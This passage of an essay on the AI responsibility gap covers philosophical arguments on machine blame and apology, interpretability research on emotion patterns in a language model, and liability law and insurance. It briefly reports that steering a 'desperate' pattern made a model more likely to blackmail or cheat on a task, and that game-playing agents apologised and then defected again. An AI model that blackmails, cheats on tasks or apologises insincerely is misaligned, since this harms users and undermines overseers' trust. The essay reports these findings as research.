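Danaher goes further and welcomes responsibility gaps for tragic choices, in which a person must fail one moral duty to meet another, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People may persuade themselves that the choice is not tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and bear the psychological consequences. Letting a machine choose could reduce these problems, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

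Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome the gap in Snapper's case. The patient in the MYCIN case needed a drug that worked, and no other duty conflicted with providing it. Stanford's priority list for COVID-19 vaccines is closer to what Danaher means, but the residents had good reason to ask who had chosen the criteria.

### Does the gap survive in 2026?

Recent papers have extended the argument to AI agents, which can act with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds a gap because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does, so it is hard to blame any one of them. But complete control is too high a standard, since employers do not have it over their staff and are still sometimes to blame for what their staff do. Kiener's account would also predict the difficulty of choosing one culprit.

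*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that a machine either can govern itself by norms or cannot, and that systems built on optimisation cannot. Responsibility therefore stays with the designers who chose the architecture, the deployers who chose where to use it and the operators who must check its output. This is a good reply to anyone who assigns part of the responsibility to the machine, but it does not answer Matthias, because people do not gain control over a machine just because it cannot bear responsibility. The duty to check output is also hard to apply to his lung-cancer program, which is meant for places where nobody has the expertise to check it.

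*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) derives an impossibility theorem about governing groups of people and AI agents. Its axioms rest partly on ideas from the philosophical debate about the responsibility gap, so someone who rejects those ideas can reject the theorem too.

Coleman's summary of Snapper leaves open who should pay the premium, and a proposal in *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) could help answer that. When nobody seems responsible for a harm, the paper would assign responsibility mainly to people who had a certain kind of prior control and expected to benefit personally. In the elevator case, that suggests the manufacturer and the building's owner. The proposal is doubtful as a rule about blame, since hoping for a profit does not make an unforeseeable accident anyone's fault. I find it more convincing as a rule about payment, because people who expect to gain from a machine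 can fairly be asked to cover the losses it causes.

Even a good rule may be of little use if nobody can find the people it applies to. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that its controllers may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The victim has no way to demand an answer from these controllers, even if, as Kiener could say, they still owe one.

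## Can an AI system itself be blamed or sued today?

If nobody can find the people behind an AI agent, a victim may have only the agent left to blame or sue. According to Coleman's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Snapper thought blaming a computer would be misplaced because it cannot have an attitude such as regret towards its decisions. Suing the agent might still be useful. Language models, developed since Snapper wrote, can act as agents and often apologise fluently. Whether these apologies affect his argument is a philosophical and partly an experimental question. Meanwhile, lawmakers and courts have had to decide who pays for the harm.

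### Does a language model choose anything?

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that sampling a token is not a choice, because randomness makes an answer unpredictable without making anyone its author.

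Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to an action and regards the action as its own. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise having broken it, whereas someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure has committed to nothing. Keshet thinks language models also commit to nothing. Their words are about the world only because people interpret them that way, just as people interpret a thermometer's reading as the temperature. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, but it has not made a mistake.

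If Keshet is right, Snapper conceded too much when he allowed that computers choose. But the point about sampling does little to show that Keshet is right. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet himself ties free will to acting for reasons, which has nothing to do with unpredictability. Some AI agents draft several repairs to a faulty program, test each one and keep the one that works, which looks more like Samuel's checkers program comparing moves than like a random draw.

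Keshet replies that a system can select by likelihood or by an external score without recognising a reason as a reason. This reply assumes that nothing a model produces has meaning for the model itself, which Keshet supports largely with John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Readers who reject Searle's argument will need another reason to accept that assumption. Keshet also describes training as only predicting human text, with the model never generating its own. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Prediction alone therefore no longer explains what these systems can do, although a high score is not a commitment either.

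### Responsibility without feeling

Semler (2025) argues for the other side in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, but the argument concerns machines that do not exist yet. Semler imagines a robot with every sophisticated capacity except conscious experience, and argues that it could still act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter. Semler holds that these capacities are enough for moral responsibility.

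The argument concerns the role of feeling in each capacity. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. On a popular view, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Moral understanding consists of abilities such as following an explanation of why an act was wrong, explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like.

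An opponent can answer that those people have at least felt some pain. Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so Semler cannot offer a counterexample, and instead asks opponents to explain why a little experience of pain would make the difference.

On the better reading of Snapper, a computer's incapacity for regret shows that it never wanted one outcome over another. This reading runs into a problem if desire needs no feeling, because a machine could then want patients to recover. After recommending the wrong drug, it could acknowledge the error, explain what was wrong with its reasoning and offer the family compensation, all without distress. Snapper would then have to say that the distress itself matters.

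Whether it makes sense to blame an AI system depends on what blame is for. Gogoshin surveys the main answers in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024). Miranda Fricker holds that blame aims to inspire remorse, which she describes as a "pained moral perception of the wrong one has done". On that view Snapper was right, because it is futile to blame something that cannot feel that pain. Daniel Dennett thinks people hold one another responsible to discourage wrongdoing, so an agent would only need to be rational enough for penalties to influence it. Others regard blame as a protest, which can be worth making to the rest of the community even when the wrongdoer is unmoved.

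In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that machines without consciousness would have at most functional equivalents of emotions rather than felt emotions, and that this difference matters for relationships and some forms of responsibility. So there can be reason to prefer a human decision maker to an equally competent machine, even if both are genuine moral agents.

Neither paper says that current systems qualify. Semler excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, and expects real artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) take a bolder position in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They describe self-driving cars, healthcare robots and autonomous weapons as already in use, and argue that some systems of this kind can be morally responsible in an everyday sense of the term.

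### Apologies from machines

It is unclear whether an AI system that states regret has any. An experiment in *From Apology to Action* (2026) let AI agents apologise and pay compensation between rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or defect. In two exchanges, after one agent had just exploited the other's cooperation, both agents produced the same sentence: "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." A payment accompanied the apology in only one of these exchanges. Elsewhere, cooperative language sometimes came just before both agents defected again.

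Words are poor evidence of regret if they fit either side of a betrayal equally well. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a serious apology expresses remorse and takes responsibility, which only a moral agent can do. That is a reason to distrust the words, but a system could still have some state resembling regret behind them.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for such states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, including "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them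 a pattern for each emotion, which they could measure or artificially strengthen.

Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to resort to blackmail or to cheat on a task, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely. The researchers also had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into a score for each activity. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern while the model processed an activity's description lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average.

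The model therefore has preferences of a kind, and something that influences them as an emotion might. This is more than MYCIN had and comes close to desire as Semler describes it. But the scores record choices between descriptions of activities, and the model did not have to pursue any of the activities or give anything up for them.

It is also hard to say whose emotion the patterns represent, because the same patterns respond to the feelings of the user, of fictional characters and of the assistant that the model plays. For example, the "guilty" pattern responds when a user writes about forgetting their mother's birthday. A novelist can similarly describe a murderer's remorse without feeling any. The patterns also follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's regret usually lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues do not think this settles the matter, because a model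 can use earlier text to represent the same emotion again. They conclude that the model represents emotions in ways that affect its behaviour, but draw no conclusion about whether it feels them.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that better evidence would be emotional states that follow the system's own history and that the emotion concepts in its training text cannot fully explain. Regret, for example, would have to arise because the system itself recommended the wrong drug, not merely because people usually apologise at that point in a conversation. One test would be to insert into the record a mistake the system never made. If its "regretful" activity were the same as after a real mistake, it would be responding to the text rather than to what it had done.

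Asking an AI system about its internal states is not a reliable way to learn what they are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that planted a known concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's report depended on it. Models could sometimes report their states accurately, but not consistently. The paper adds that even an accurate report may come from training alone, as when a model correctly calls itself a language model without inspecting its internal states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a planted "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where the answer formed. Yet the model reported pain hardly more often than in matched controls, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points. A model may therefore express regret without any corresponding internal state, or fail to report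 a state it does have.

In 1985 it was easy to accept that a computer could not regret anything, because no program of the time had a state that anyone might mistake for regret. Whether current models can regret anything is now a question for experiments. Nobody has shown that a model has a state that functions as regret, so a chatbot's apology is not yet a reason to blame it.

### Quasi-responsibility

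In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Bernd Carsten Stahl, who worked on computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, accepted that computers lack the usual qualifications for responsibility. They have no intentions, freedom or emotions, and nobody can deter them, because they do not fear punishment. But he argued that people ascribe responsibility to one another to bring about a better state of society through rewards and penalties. If treating a computer as responsible would serve that purpose, he argued, people could do so without deciding whether it is a person.

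Snapper proposed that people could attach blame or financial liability to software itself, and in the extreme case "sentence" it to death by banning its use. He called this "quasi-responsibility" because he saw that it would be a fallacy to conclude that computers *are* responsible just because it would be good if they were. His example is a multinational corporation's planning software, which may put people out of work even though nobody can trace its outputs to any individual.

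Snapper's insurance would be one way to put this into practice. The likeness is probably a coincidence, since Stahl's references include Bechtel's 1985 article but not Snapper's. The two proposals leave a similar gap. Stahl says that every sanction on a computer eventually affects people, such as its users, developers or shareholders, but he does not say which of them should bear it. He insists that quasi-responsibility must not excuse people in general, and leaves the division of responsibility between people and machines for later work.

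He also left open whether the responsible computer is the hardware, the software or some combination. That question has become harder now that thousands of businesses may use the same language model. Banning the model after one fatal error would punish all of them, but banning only a single hospital's version would leave the same flaw in use everywhere else.

### How the law answered

The European Parliament came close to Snapper's idea in a resolution of February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated ones, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that companies were not a precedent because human beings represent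 and direct them. By October 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons but still wanted compulsory insurance, now to be bought by the operators of high-risk systems.

The Commission never proposed making AI systems themselves liable. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had caused the harm, but the Commission announced its withdrawal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It replaces a directive from July 1985, three months before Snapper's article appeared.

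Under American law, too, an AI system cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, it is not a legal person (anything the law allows to hold duties, own property and be sued, such as a human being or a company). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood, and Utah's law also covers land, plants and weather. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Colorado's 2026 law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. It divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, and assigns none to the system.

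Some defendants have still tried to blame the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that bereavement fares could be claimed after the flight. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot had no money or insurance, so holding it liable instead of the airline would have left the passenger without compensation.

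Lawyers, too, can be held responsible for an AI system's errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers vouched for the opinions when the court questioned them, and the judge imposed sanctions. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool drafted it. This rule is fair even by Matthias's standard of control, because a lawyer can look up every case before filing.

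These rules make it harder to use the computer as a scapegoat, but most of them do little for the patient in Snapper's original case, whom a well-made program injured:

| Rule | Who can be liable | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer and some others in the supply chain | That the product was defective and caused the harm |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | The usual grounds for a claim, such as negligence |
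| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and deployers | Unlawful discrimination |
| Snapper's scheme | The computer, through its insurance | Presumably, that the computer's error caused the harm |

The European directive comes nearest, since it does not require fault and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A skin cancer program that is advertised as 94% accurate and achieves that rate may not be defective when it misses a particular cancer, and its manufacturer would then owe the patient nothing.

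Coleman's entry cites Edmund Ronald and Moshe Sipper, who predicted in 2001 that once computers could pass as human in conversation, the practice of holding manufacturers responsible would eventually break down. Computers can now do this, but so far lawmakers have extended manufacturers' responsibility.

### Who holds the policy?

Insurance for AI exists, but the insured party is a company. The closest match to Snapper's scheme is in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctronic says it obtained malpractice insurance covering the system. A patient still could not sue the system, least of all in Utah, and would have to sue the company or a doctor. The policy would pay on behalf of whichever defendant it covers.

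Other policies are further from what Snapper had in mind. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer businesses cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than they did when the insurer first assessed them. Under such terms, a cancer detector that stayed at 94% accuracy would trigger no payment for the patients it misdiagnosed. For insurers that would rather avoid the risk, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy contains one has to pay for the excluded harm with its own money, and its victims may get nothing if it can't.

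An insurer could pay on the machine's own behalf only if the law made the machine a legal person in at least some respects. Leibo and colleagues, who want courts to be able to sanction some agents directly, treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, much as Stahl separated the useful part of responsibility from the rest. An AI agent could have a duty to pay for harm without any right to vote or to stay switched on, and nobody would have to determine whether it was conscious. The proposal makes most sense for agents without a traceable owner, because under the laws of California, Colorado and the EU there must be a person or a company to pursue.

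The main objection is that owners would use the new legal person to shield themselves from liability, much as Roman owners could with a slave's fund. Companies already give owners some of this protection, but a court can sometimes make a company's owners pay, and it can punish directors who break the law. An agent with no owner has no person behind it for a court to pursue, and the threat of losing its assets would influence it only if its designers had made it try to keep them. Compulsory insurance would deal with the shortage of money, but the agent would have to pay the premiums from its earnings, and an insurer would have to accept a customer with nobody to answer questions after an accident.
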